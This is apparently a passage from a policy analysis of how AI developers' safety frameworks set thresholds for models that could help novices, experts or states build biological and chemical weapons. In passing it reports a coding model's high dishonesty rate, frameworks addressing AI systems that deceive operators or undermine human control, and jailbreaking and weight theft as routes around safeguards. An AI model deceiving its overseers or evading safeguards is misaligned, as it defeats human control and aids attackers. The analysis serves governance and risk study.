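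That conclusion holds only if the thief keeps the model private. An employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards, much as happened with the "Spicy" version of Llama 2. The company could not recall the published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. So the number of thieves is a poor measure of how many people a theft could equip.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky proposed criteria for choosing thresholds, which he called tripwires. He wrote that companies had published theirs "with little explanation of how they were arrived at", but he did not blame them, since thorough research could have taken years. He looked for capabilities that might appear fairly soon, that developers could test for, and that would be hard to make safe. They also had to carry at least a real possibility of a catastrophe costing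 more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

Two of his six tripwires concerned chemical and biological weapons. One covered models that could advise a non-expert on producing a basic weapon, and the other covered models that could raise moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a team of top experts. He and his collaborators had made rough damage estimates for the candidate tripwires, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of them.

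### The formula

A simple formula makes the argument easier to check:

expected successful attacks a year = people × share who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

"Expected" means the average over many years, so 0.01 attacks a year is one per century. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
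| Attempts a year | 0.001 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of success with the model | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacks a year that the model adds | 0.0001 | About 0.01 |

Even with the model's help, 999 out of 1,000 novice attempts fail. But novices add about 100 times as many successful attacks as experts, because novices make ten attempts a year and experts make one every thousand years.

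The result depends on how much the model helps novices. The experts add 0.0001 attacks a year, so the novices, who make ten attempts a year, add more only if the model raises their chance of success by more than one in 100,000. A weaker model that doubled the experts' chance of success but raised the novices' from one in a million to two in a million would add ten times as many expert attacks as novice ones.

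Biosecurity researchers had studied this trade-off before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many attackers with few resources or the few with great resources pose the larger biological risk. Their model treats an attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. They concluded that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

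In another invented example, an expert has a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack and a novice has a 30% chance, but there are 10,000 times as many novices, and everyone is equally willing to try. Over ten steps, the expert succeeds about 35% of the time and the novice about 6 times in a million, so an attack is more likely to come from an expert. Over two steps, the figures are 81% and 9%, and an attack is far more likely to come from a novice. Novices become the more likely source when the number of steps falls from nine to eight. A model that completes or removes a few steps could therefore shift most of the risk from experts to novices fairly suddenly, but until then experts would remain the larger danger.

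### Are experts more likely to try?

The first example assumes that experts and novices are equally willing to attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, uses a fuller version of the formula that drops this assumption. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti drew his estimates from case studies, surveys and interviews. Where a cell in the table has two figures, the second applies if AI becomes a capable coach for both laboratory work and planning.

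| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome other obstacles, such as detection | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
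| Share of total risk | 70%, then 18% | 23%, then 63% | 8%, then 19% |

The last row is calculated from Righetti's central estimates. This assumes the figures for other obstacles are success rates, the reading that best fits his totals.

Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as STEM graduates. Even so, people without doctorates account for about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. This is partly because he assumes AI would double their willingness to try, but without that assumption their share would still be about four-fifths. On these estimates, the argument from the number of potential attackers holds even if skilled people are much more likely to attempt an attack.

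However, the margin is much smaller in his estimates than in the invented example. They include only about 130 STEM graduates for each biologist, and the biologists are ten times as likely to try and twice as likely to overcome the other obstacles. If the biologists' laboratory success rose by 20 percentage points and the graduates' willingness stayed the same, the graduates' success would have to rise by about 3 points to add as much risk. That is 3,000 times the break-even point of one in 100,000. The model would have to coach graduates well in laboratory work, since slight help would not be enough.

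Righetti's central estimate is that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his work, and their median estimates were for a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. All these figures are judgments about events that have never happened. Righetti and Karnofsky also commented on or discussed each other's work, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

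It is not certain that experts are more willing to attack than novices. If their reputations hold them back, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, they are less likely to attack, and the case for focusing on novices is stronger. Righetti assumes they are more likely to attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a single case, so they are weak evidence of how often specialists try compared with everyone else.

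### Would attackers choose biology?

The formula must include the share of people who would try to make a biological weapon rather than another kind, and keep at it. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after its biological work failed, and most violent people choose simpler weapons from the start. Righetti estimates that of those prepared to spend one month on a biological weapon, about a third would persist for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He thinks it plausible that the others would switch to easier weapons, such as conventional explosives.

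This reduces the number of serious attempts. A model that helped only the few who would persevere for a year anyway would not raise the average much. To be dangerous, it would have to help people who now give up after three to six months get results before they quit, so saving time could matter as much as supplying knowledge.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to technological limits. Its author believes that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Jefferson and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that terrorists seldom sought mass casualties with biological agents.

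The rarity of successful attacks doesn't show how many people are willing to attempt one, because the number of successes depends on both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Ten attempts a year with a one in a million chance of success would produce 0.00001 successful attacks a year, and so would one attempt per century with a one in 1,000 chance. If a model raised the chance of success to 1 in 100, the first case would produce a successful attack every ten years on average, and the second would produce one every 10,000 years. Records of failed plots help distinguish the two cases because they show that someone tried, but they miss people who gave up early or never attracted attention.

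People may also become more willing to attempt an attack. Gopal and colleagues thought that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy, and Righetti allows for an increase in willingness in the higher figures for AI-assisted graduates. If willingness does increase, a count of past attempts would understate how many people would try once success seemed possible.

### Does advice help without practical skill?

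Karnofsky suggested that an expert might be able to guide a relative novice remotely, especially through continuous conversation with pictures and video. If so, a model with an expert's knowledge could do the same for millions of people. He noted that researchers were still testing this claim. The tacit-knowledge studies give reason to doubt it, because even people who learned a skill beside an expert could not always repeat it in another laboratory.

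The Carnegie Endowment paper proposed an experiment that needs no AI. Some participants would do harmless laboratory tasks with an expert available by text message, and others without one. If a human expert could not get novices through the work, a model with similar knowledge probably could not either. The transcripts would also show where people get stuck and which questions a model would have to answer.

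With the first example's numbers, critics who stress practical skill would have to show that advice raises a novice's chance of success by less than one in 100,000. Showing that nearly all novices would fail is not enough, because that is already a premise of the argument.

But no practical experiment can measure an effect that small. If nobody succeeds in a trial of 300 people, researchers can usually conclude only that the true success rate is probably below about 1% (three divided by the number of participants). Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people, and one in 100,000 about 300,000. If the pool of potential attackers is large enough, proponents of the actor-pool argument could therefore dismiss almost any reassuring trial as too small.

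A larger threshold avoids this problem. Righetti considers a model that raises the share of STEM graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task over three months by 10 percentage points. If 1% could do it without the model, a trial with roughly 100 people in each group would probably detect the change. The trial would still overstate how many could carry out an attack, because the organisers provide the equipment and participants don't have to avoid the police.

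### Counting harm as well as attacks

The formula treats all successful attacks as equal, but an expert may be able to do far more damage. Multiplying each group's result by its average harm per successful attack corrects for that. In the first example, if expert attacks killed 100 times as many people as novice attacks, the two groups would add equal expected harm. If experts were also ten times as likely to try, they would add ten times as much as the novices.

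Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and worse weapons matters here. For known threats, the harm may depend little on who the attacker is, because a contagious virus spreads the same way whoever releases it. Righetti uses the same estimate of 2.5 million deaths for any outbreak that takes hold. He estimates that AI coaching in laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and that adding help with discovering viruses could raise the total to 50,000.

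Karnofsky gave novel weapons and state programmes their own tripwire because a deliberately engineered weapon could do much more damage than a natural pandemic. He added that the safeguards might have to be stronger, because a state can put more effort into jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. That is a good reason to rank help to states above help to novices, but it does not settle where to rank help to an individual expert working on a known weapon, which neither of his weapons tripwires covers.

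Severity also affects whether defenders have time to adapt. Karnofsky argued that if a model made fraud easier, banks could respond to the first cases before losses became too great. But a single epidemic could cause enormous damage before anyone had learned from it. He allowed that controls on materials, such as screening DNA orders, might keep the risk down even if expert advice were available to everyone. In that case, a large pool of advised novices would add far fewer attacks.

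### The ordering problem

A model can give experts a little help before it can guide a novice through the whole process, so a list of tiers ordered by capability would start with help to experts. OpenAI, with its Medium level, and Microsoft, in its 2025 framework, both followed this order, but both treated help to experts as less serious than help to novices.

If models can give experts dangerous help before they can do the same for novices, it seems odd to require strong safeguards only once they can help novices. Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk without AI help, so they are also the group that most needs watching at the start.

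The usual reply is that small gains for a small group add little risk. In the first example, even doubling the experts' success would add only one attack in 10,000 years. Karnofsky argued that safeguards should, in principle, prevent enough expected damage to outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses or restrictions on them. Those downsides could be large for experts, because a filter strict enough to refuse a virologist's small question would probably also block a good deal of ordinary research.

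A developer can also protect a model that has not reached a threshold. Karnofsky reserved tripwires for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation, and thought developers should adopt cheap ones as soon as a risk seemed even somewhat plausible. Anthropic trained models below ASL-3 to refuse harmful requests and used automated systems to detect misuse. An expert seeking help would face those measures, but not the stronger ones designed to withstand a determined attacker.

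The tiers do not have to follow the order in which abilities appear. Anthropic observed in March 2025 that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A developer can order the tiers by the safeguards they require, which puts uplift to novices below uplift to states. It can also leave out abilities that it thinks add too little risk to justify a tier.

Whether help to experts belongs in that last group depends on the size of the gain. If AI doubled the success rate of Righetti's biologists and helped nobody else, the total risk would rise by about 70%, compared with roughly a sevenfold rise when it helps everyone. If it raised their success rate only from 20% to 22%, the total would rise by about 7%. The reply is persuasive for the smaller gain but much weaker for the larger one. A model might provide the larger gain well before it could guide a novice, and a framework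 whose lowest tier is help to novices would not require new safeguards at that point.

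## May 2024 to February 2025: the Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Sixteen developers committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework by February 2025. Thirteen of them had not yet done so in the autumn of 2024, when Karnofsky and Anthropic were setting out the argument from numbers. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February. Although they had made the same commitments and could read the same three earlier frameworks, each described the dangerous user of a model differently.

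### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also agreed to check whether a model had crossed or was close to a threshold, explain how it would keep the risk below that point, and decide in advance what to do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company's framework covering these commitments was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

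Companies could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the model's planned deployment, provided that someone could tell whether a model had crossed it. They also agreed to take advice from governments and other trusted parties, explain how they chose their thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

The commitments don't name a type of attacker, mention weapons or define a severe risk. The closest they come is a reference to "foreseeable use and misuse". Thresholds are supposed to be consistent with treaties that a company's home government has joined. For most signatories these would include the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty doesn't distinguish between weapon makers by skill. The governments at the summit were slightly more specific. Twenty-seven countries agreed to work together in future on thresholds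 for severe risks, including the building of biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

A company could therefore keep its promise whether it set thresholds for novices, experts, both or neither. The commitments help explain why so many frameworks exist, but not why most single out novices. They also only partly succeeded in getting companies to publish frameworks. Ten of the sixteen companies appear in METR's December 2025 list of developers with frameworks. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

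### Amazon's single threshold

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets one threshold for all CBRN weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and so enables "a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Amazon will not release such a model to the public until it has suitable safeguards. It tests each model's maximum capabilities first, and then whether the safeguards hold.

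Amazon's CBRN threshold covers only help to non-specialists, and it is the framework's only CBRN tier. A model that helped a virologist design a new pathogen would not cross it. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research also mentions "enhanced CBRN weapons", but it applies only to a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models.

The word "reliably" in Amazon's threshold fits badly with the argument from the number of potential attackers, because that argument is about people who mostly fail. The threshold would not cover the model in the earlier invented example, in which only 1 in 1,000 novice attempts with the model succeeded. It would probably also miss the 10% chance of success at which Karnofsky had suggested worrying, since few people would call a method that fails nine times out of ten reliable. Amazon could answer that a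 usable threshold has to be higher than 1 in 1,000 because no trial can detect so small an effect, but a trial could detect a 10% chance of success.

Amazon's cybersecurity threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, whereas its weapons threshold covers anyone short of a specialist. Amazon does not explain the difference, although under the Seoul commitments companies were to explain how they decided on their thresholds. One possible reason is that undergraduate-level hackers are common and can already do some damage, while almost nobody without specialist training can make a biological weapon.

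The Frontier Model Forum reproduced the same wording in May 2025. That July, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) reported the results of using automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies to test Amazon's Nova Premier model under the framework. Amazon was still testing models under a framework of the same name in January 2026.

### Meta's small cells

Meta (2025) begins with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the people who might cause them. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, lists three chemical and biological outcomes:

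- CB 1: people of low and moderate skill gain known weapons of medium impact
- CB 2: highly skilled people gain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents
- CB 3: highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities

Each outcome has one or more threat scenarios. In the first scenario for CB 1, "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" acquire enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. In the second, they can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". Meta does not define low or moderate skill. The abilities it lists for a model that could help these cells include doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and skill at summarising technical material for non-experts.

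CB 1 to CB 3 were scenarios, not tiers. Meta's tiers were Moderate, High and Critical, and they depended on how much a model contributed to any of the scenarios, whoever the attacker was. A model that gave significant uplift was High, and Meta would not release it. A model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario was Critical if Meta could not mitigate the risk, and Meta would stop developing it. A model that gave novices significant help towards a known weapon therefore had the same rating as one that gave a well-resourced team of experts significant help towards a worse weapon.

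Meta also left out some combinations, including experts making a known weapon of medium impact, the case that OpenAI had rated Medium in 2023. This is probably because one of Meta's four conditions for including an outcome is that it must be "net new", meaning that this kind of attacker could not already achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Skilled people may already be able to make a medium-impact weapon, so a model that helps them adds nothing new by this standard. The condition therefore tends to pair novices with familiar weapons and experts with exceptional ones. It also does not count a model that helps experts succeed more often at something they can already do.

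The Critical standard was also demanding because it applied only if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could say that attackers had an alternative. The High standard did not require the model to be unique. But Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so the baseline would rise as rivals' models improved.

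Even a model that uniquely enabled a scenario might not stay Critical. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model could move down to High. This procedure reflects the long-standing point that attackers need more than information and laboratory skill, but it also allows Meta to rewrite its threshold after a model has reached it.

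These definitions mattered a great deal to Meta because it releases the weights of many of its models. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, called open-source AI "essential" to American leadership in technology and to national security. A rule against releasing High models restricts such a company more than a rule requiring stronger filters on a chatbot.

The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. CB 1 still concerns people of low and moderate skill with known, medium-impact weapons, but Meta rewrote both scenarios. The first no longer requires the cells to gain operational as well as scientific ability. The second now covers cells that learn to increase the impact of "otherwise low-impact attacks", and no longer mentions laboratory protocols. A model could now contribute to that scenario without teaching anyone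 to work consistently in a laboratory, so the threshold for helping novices is probably easier to reach.

Meta also changed its main test. A model is now High if deploying it could "substantially contribute to" a scenario, meaning that it could be a material factor. Only part of the Critical definition requires the model to be the one essential factor. Meta also made the consequences milder, changing the label for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and the label for Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change at High is smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta had also told its teams in the first version to reduce a High model's risk to Moderate.

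In April 2026 Meta also amended the "net new" condition so that the baseline is what attackers could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta can therefore no longer dismiss a risk because a rival's model is just as dangerous. But Meta kept its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models. The two baselines could lead to different conclusions about the same model, since a novice might do far better with Meta's model than with a search engine, but no better than with an existing chatbot.

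Meta is unusually specific about when safeguards are good enough. In its example, a model above the Moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of questions that could support biological weapons development. The figure falls to 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting around refusals, so a model could give unsafe answers to more than half of the questions under attack and still meet the standard. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models. The standard matters a great deal for novices because they need help at many stages. However, even a safeguard that often fails might frustrate a novice who cannot tell which answers to trust.

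### Why Microsoft puts the least skilled at the top

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defines the danger as "significant capability uplift to an actor" seeking to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon. Microsoft considers the actor's skill only when it rates a model as low, medium, high or critical. The Frontier Model Forum reproduced the medium, high and critical levels as they stood in May 2025.

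A model is rated Medium if it gives "some assistance" that increases an existing expert's ability to develop a known threat. It is rated High if it gives "meaningful uplift" either to a medium-skilled person with a known threat or to an expert with a novel one. It is rated Critical if it gives an expert meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it "significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled actor" developing and delivering a known one.

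The table applies the texts of early 2025 to four hypothetical models. In each case, the model gives enough help to meet the company's standard, and the person described is the least skilled person it can help.

| Whom the model helps, and with what | Amazon | Meta, version 1.1 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virologist with a doctorate, with a known threat | No threshold | High or Critical, but only for a high-impact agent and a well-resourced group | Medium |
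| A science graduate, with a known threat | CBRN threshold | High or Critical | High |
| A person with no scientific training, with a known threat | CBRN threshold | High or Critical | Critical |
| A virologist with a doctorate, with a novel threat | No threshold | High or Critical, for a group with extensive resources | High or Critical |

For known weapons, Microsoft orders its tiers by how much help the model must give, starting with experts, who need the least, and ending with laypeople, who need the most. The order that became standard during 2025 starts with novices and moves to more capable attackers and more dangerous weapons at each tier.

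The reversal is smaller if one compares the actors' skills instead of their labels. Microsoft's "medium-skilled actor" has a STEM education, as does Anthropic's novice, so the same model could cross Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold and reach Microsoft's second-highest level. The "low-skilled actor" at the top of Microsoft's scale is less capable than the novice most other companies had in mind, and a company that doesn't consider laypeople separately has no reason to place them above graduates.

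Microsoft's order has the advantage that its Medium level covers help to experts with known threats, which Amazon's threshold does not. But "some assistance" is enough for Medium, and even very large assistance would stay there, because High covers experts only for novel weapons. Microsoft would therefore rate a model that doubled the success rate of biologists with doctorates no higher than one that saved them a few hours of reading. On Righetti's estimates, the doubling would raise the total risk by about 70%, even if the model helped nobody else.

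Microsoft's levels closely follow those in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, but the framework was public, so anyone could have used it as a model. Microsoft's levels generally required help to "develop and deliver" a weapon, whereas OpenAI's concerned creating one. Microsoft also left out OpenAI's clause about a model completing the whole process without people. OpenAI dropped this arrangement of levels in April 2025, two months after Microsoft published its version.

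Microsoft's February 2026 version keeps the general definition of the CBRN capability, which still refers to "an actor" without describing that person's skill.

### xAI's test scores

xAI published two drafts around the time of the Paris summit. The first, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), is dated 10 February, the day the summit opened. The company wrote that it would choose its benchmarks and set its thresholds "in a future version". It had met the deadline for publishing a framework without yet deciding on the thresholds that the framework was supposed to contain.

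xAI's draft of 20 February lists the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images about practical laboratory skill in virology, with a placeholder threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)". For comparison, it gives the average score of expert virologists as 22.1%. A threshold of this kind describes a model's knowledge and does not specify who might use the model. The Seoul text let companies define thresholds this way, or in almost any other terms that someone could check.

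Scores are easier to check than predictions about novices, but harder to interpret. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Amazon's model scored 29% on the same virology test. That is nearly twice xAI's example threshold and above the virologists' average, if the two companies ran the test in the same way. But on BioLP-bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model scored 24%, well below the expert average of 38.4% that METR gives in its template for smaller developers. Neither score shows whether someone without training could do anything with the model's answers.

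A model can also score low either because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge and refuses to answer. Only a lack of knowledge would reassure anyone worried about stolen weights or a skilful jailbreak. In its later tests, OpenAI therefore counted refusals as correct answers. xAI did the opposite in its actual standard, which allowed a model to answer at most 1 in 20 restricted questions. A model could meet that limit whether it knew almost nothing or knew enough to train a virologist but refused.

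xAI published the finished version, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), on 20 August. The framework warns that without safeguards, advanced models could "lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" seeking CBRN or cyber weapons, and could help people overcome bottlenecks in developing them. As in the White House commitments of July 2023, a barrier to entry suggests an outsider, but "bad actors" describes only people's intent. xAI's heightened safeguards apply when a user's prompt poses a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence. Because they depend on the request, an expert who asks a dangerous question should face the same safeguards as a beginner. This covers experts pursuing known weapons, whom Amazon leaves out, but it works only if the system detects the danger in a question that a specialist may have phrased as ordinary research.

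Outsiders can at least tell more easily when a company exceeds a numerical limit than when it exceeds a threshold like Amazon's "material uplift". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from another part of xAI's framework. xAI had set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on one test. A week later it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant, and because the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4. Both points may be true, but xAI had not made them conditions of the limit.

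xAI has since renamed its framework, but its account of CBRN risk still does not define an attacker's skill. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, repeats the sentence about bad actors. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), from 30 June, refers to "a malicious actor" who might seriously injure people, property or national security. The newer text also describes "systemic risk scenarios", a term from the EU's AI Act, so European law seems to have had more influence on its vocabulary than the novice thresholds of other developers.

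### What the new authors drew on

Two of the four companies explicitly tied their frameworks to the Seoul commitments. Amazon describes its framework as consistent with the commitments and links to them in its first footnote. Meta's 2025 framework opened with a similar statement, but the 2026 version does not. The commitments do not describe the attacker that either company's framework uses.

Amazon's other references are to organizations close to the developers. It takes its explanation of uplift studies from a Frontier Model Forum brief on types of safety tests, and it thanks METR for feedback. Meta (2025) mentions that "different approaches to defining thresholds are emerging" and contrasts its own with capability-based ones, but does not name the companies behind them. Microsoft credits internal and external experts with helping it choose which capabilities to track.

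Companies writing their first framework most plausibly got the idea of a novice threshold through METR. In August 2024, METR published its first comparison of the existing policies, which let a company without one see what others had done. Its template for smaller developers also gives an example, listing among hazardous capabilities the ability to enable "a nontechnical expert" (probably a slip for "technical non-expert", since the template later proposes tests on technical non-experts) to develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon. The same entry covers help to experts with weapons of the highest severity, and METR does not rank either kind of help above the other.

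The template refers developers to the G7's Hiroshima Process for the official list of risks and to Karnofsky's tripwires, which include the argument from numbers, for examples of thresholds. Because it cites Karnofsky's paper of December 2024, this version could have been available for only about two months before the Paris deadline, and there is no sign that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or xAI copied from it. Amazon, the company that thanked METR, wrote a threshold for non-specialists but left out the half about experts.

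## October 2024 to September 2025: how revisions made novices the lowest tier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a total of six revisions to their frameworks between October 2024 and September 2025, while other developers were writing their first. At the start of that period, OpenAI was the only one of the three whose safeguards clearly began at help to novices. The same level also covered help to experts with weaker novel threats, and a lower level covered help to experts with known threats. By mid-April 2025, OpenAI had removed both expert cases, Anthropic had a threshold for novices and a higher one for state programmes, and Google DeepMind had reduced its weapons thresholds to one.

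### Anthropic specifies the attacker

The test in Anthropic's 2023 policy was whether access to a model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, whoever the attacker was. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced this with a test of the model's ability "to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to acquire, make or use CBRN weapons.

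It also set terms for measuring that assistance. Testers were to imagine attackers who had funding and up to a year but "no initial specialized expertise", and compare what they could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison was hard to make in practice. It had fixed the year to measure how much risk the current generation of models was creating. The baseline is slightly ambiguous because GPT-4 was online in 2023, but RAND and OpenAI had found no clear benefit from that year's chatbots, so whether the baseline includes them should make little difference.

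Anthropic worded the threshold in two ways. The main text required the model to help people create or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it, while the appendix, which contains the full definition, required only help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Read literally, only the appendix's wording would cover a model that could help a science graduate produce a weapon but not deploy it. Both wordings remained in the next two versions.

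The company justified the threshold by the number of people its models could turn into attackers. Its change log describes about a dozen revisions but does not mention the new description of the attacker. The closest thing to a reason in the log is that defining thresholds separately from safeguards allowed a "more targeted application of safeguards based on specific capabilities". Testers had little idea from the 2023 wording whom to recruit for an experiment, but they could at least tell from the new wording that they should look for science graduates.

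Even so, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a confidential list of the CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The public definition therefore only outlines the threshold, and outsiders cannot check a model against the details.

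The new threshold was clearer than the old one but narrower. In 2023, a model that helped only trained virologists could have reached ASL-3 if it made a catastrophe much more likely. Under version 2.0, a model had to help people with basic training to cross the weapons threshold.

At the same time, help to novices became more important to the policy as a whole. Previously, a model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic now thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. A new threshold for automated AI research required ASL-3 security against theft but did not explicitly require the ASL-3 protections against misuse, so only the weapons threshold required both.

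### A higher threshold for states

In October 2024 the novice threshold was still Anthropic's only weapons threshold. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to confirm that the model did not also need the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, but the company had not yet decided which weapons capabilities would require them.

In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic named the existing threshold CBRN-3 without changing its definition. It also added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models able to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Such a model might design novel weapons, greatly speed up existing work or remove major technical barriers. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could help a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" roughly match a world-class state weapons team.

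Anthropic said the change was meant to clarify which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections against both misuse and theft, but had not yet explained what these would involve. It also dropped its commitment to define tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

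CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 closely resemble the two weapons tripwires that Karnofsky proposed in December 2024, one for advising non-experts and one for raising moderately resourced state programmes to the level of top experts. Anthropic said it chose its capabilities based on commissioned research, input from domain experts and forecasters, and conversations with other companies, so the resemblance may reflect shared sources as much as direct borrowing.

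Like Karnofsky's pair, Anthropic's thresholds leave out an individual expert working on a known weapon. A virologist with a doctorate has far more than a basic background, but is not a state programme. A model that made such a person much more likely to succeed would cross neither threshold unless it also significantly helped novices or expert teams. Version 2.2, from May 2025, changed the security rules but kept both threshold definitions word for word.

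### Google DeepMind drops its expert level

Google DeepMind's first framework had separate biological thresholds for helping non-experts with known threats and for helping experts with novel ones. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, replaced them with a single threshold called "CBRN uplift 1". A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that serve both legitimate research and weapons work.

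The new threshold covered all CBRN weapons, not just biological ones, and no longer distinguished known threats from novel ones. Google DeepMind also made the baseline more specific, changing it from "other means" in 2024 to a world in which the attacker did not use generative AI.

The company did not explain why it had removed the expert level. It did give a reason for dropping a different threshold, for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, which it now mostly covered under the risk of AI systems undermining human control. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, lists the main changes: security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for safeguards and the new approach to AI systems that deceive their operators. It does not mention merging the biology levels. The framework allowed for adding "higher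 CCLs within existing domains" later. Google DeepMind may have thought that the danger of helping experts was too distant, or that the new threshold covered enough of that danger.

Google DeepMind also removed the word "amateur" from its cybersecurity thresholds. In 2024, one threshold covered models that let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. Its 2025 replacement covered models that cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. This suggests that the company was generally moving from skill to resources as the basis for its thresholds, rather than responding to something it had learned about biology.

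The definition of the attacker also influenced how well Google DeepMind thought developers should guard a model's weights. For CBRN uplift 1, the company recommended security level 2 on a five-level scale developed by RAND. It acknowledged that a leak could be "highly damaging", but reasoned that low-resourced actors were "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat". Like Anthropic's reason for excluding insiders, this leaves out the possibility that a more capable thief could publish the weights. So low a level of security would have been harder to defend if the threshold had also covered well-resourced experts or states.

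Google DeepMind also specified for the first time what it would have to do if a model reached a weapons threshold. Its staff would have to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and a governance body would have to approve it before the model's general release.

### What changes when resources replace skill

Attackers may lack skill, resources or both. A language model is much better at providing skill, for instance by explaining a technique, so a threshold based on skill addresses the barrier that a model is most likely to lower. A model cannot pay for a laboratory, so it helps with a lack of resources mainly indirectly, for instance by suggesting a cheaper method or reducing the number of failed attempts.

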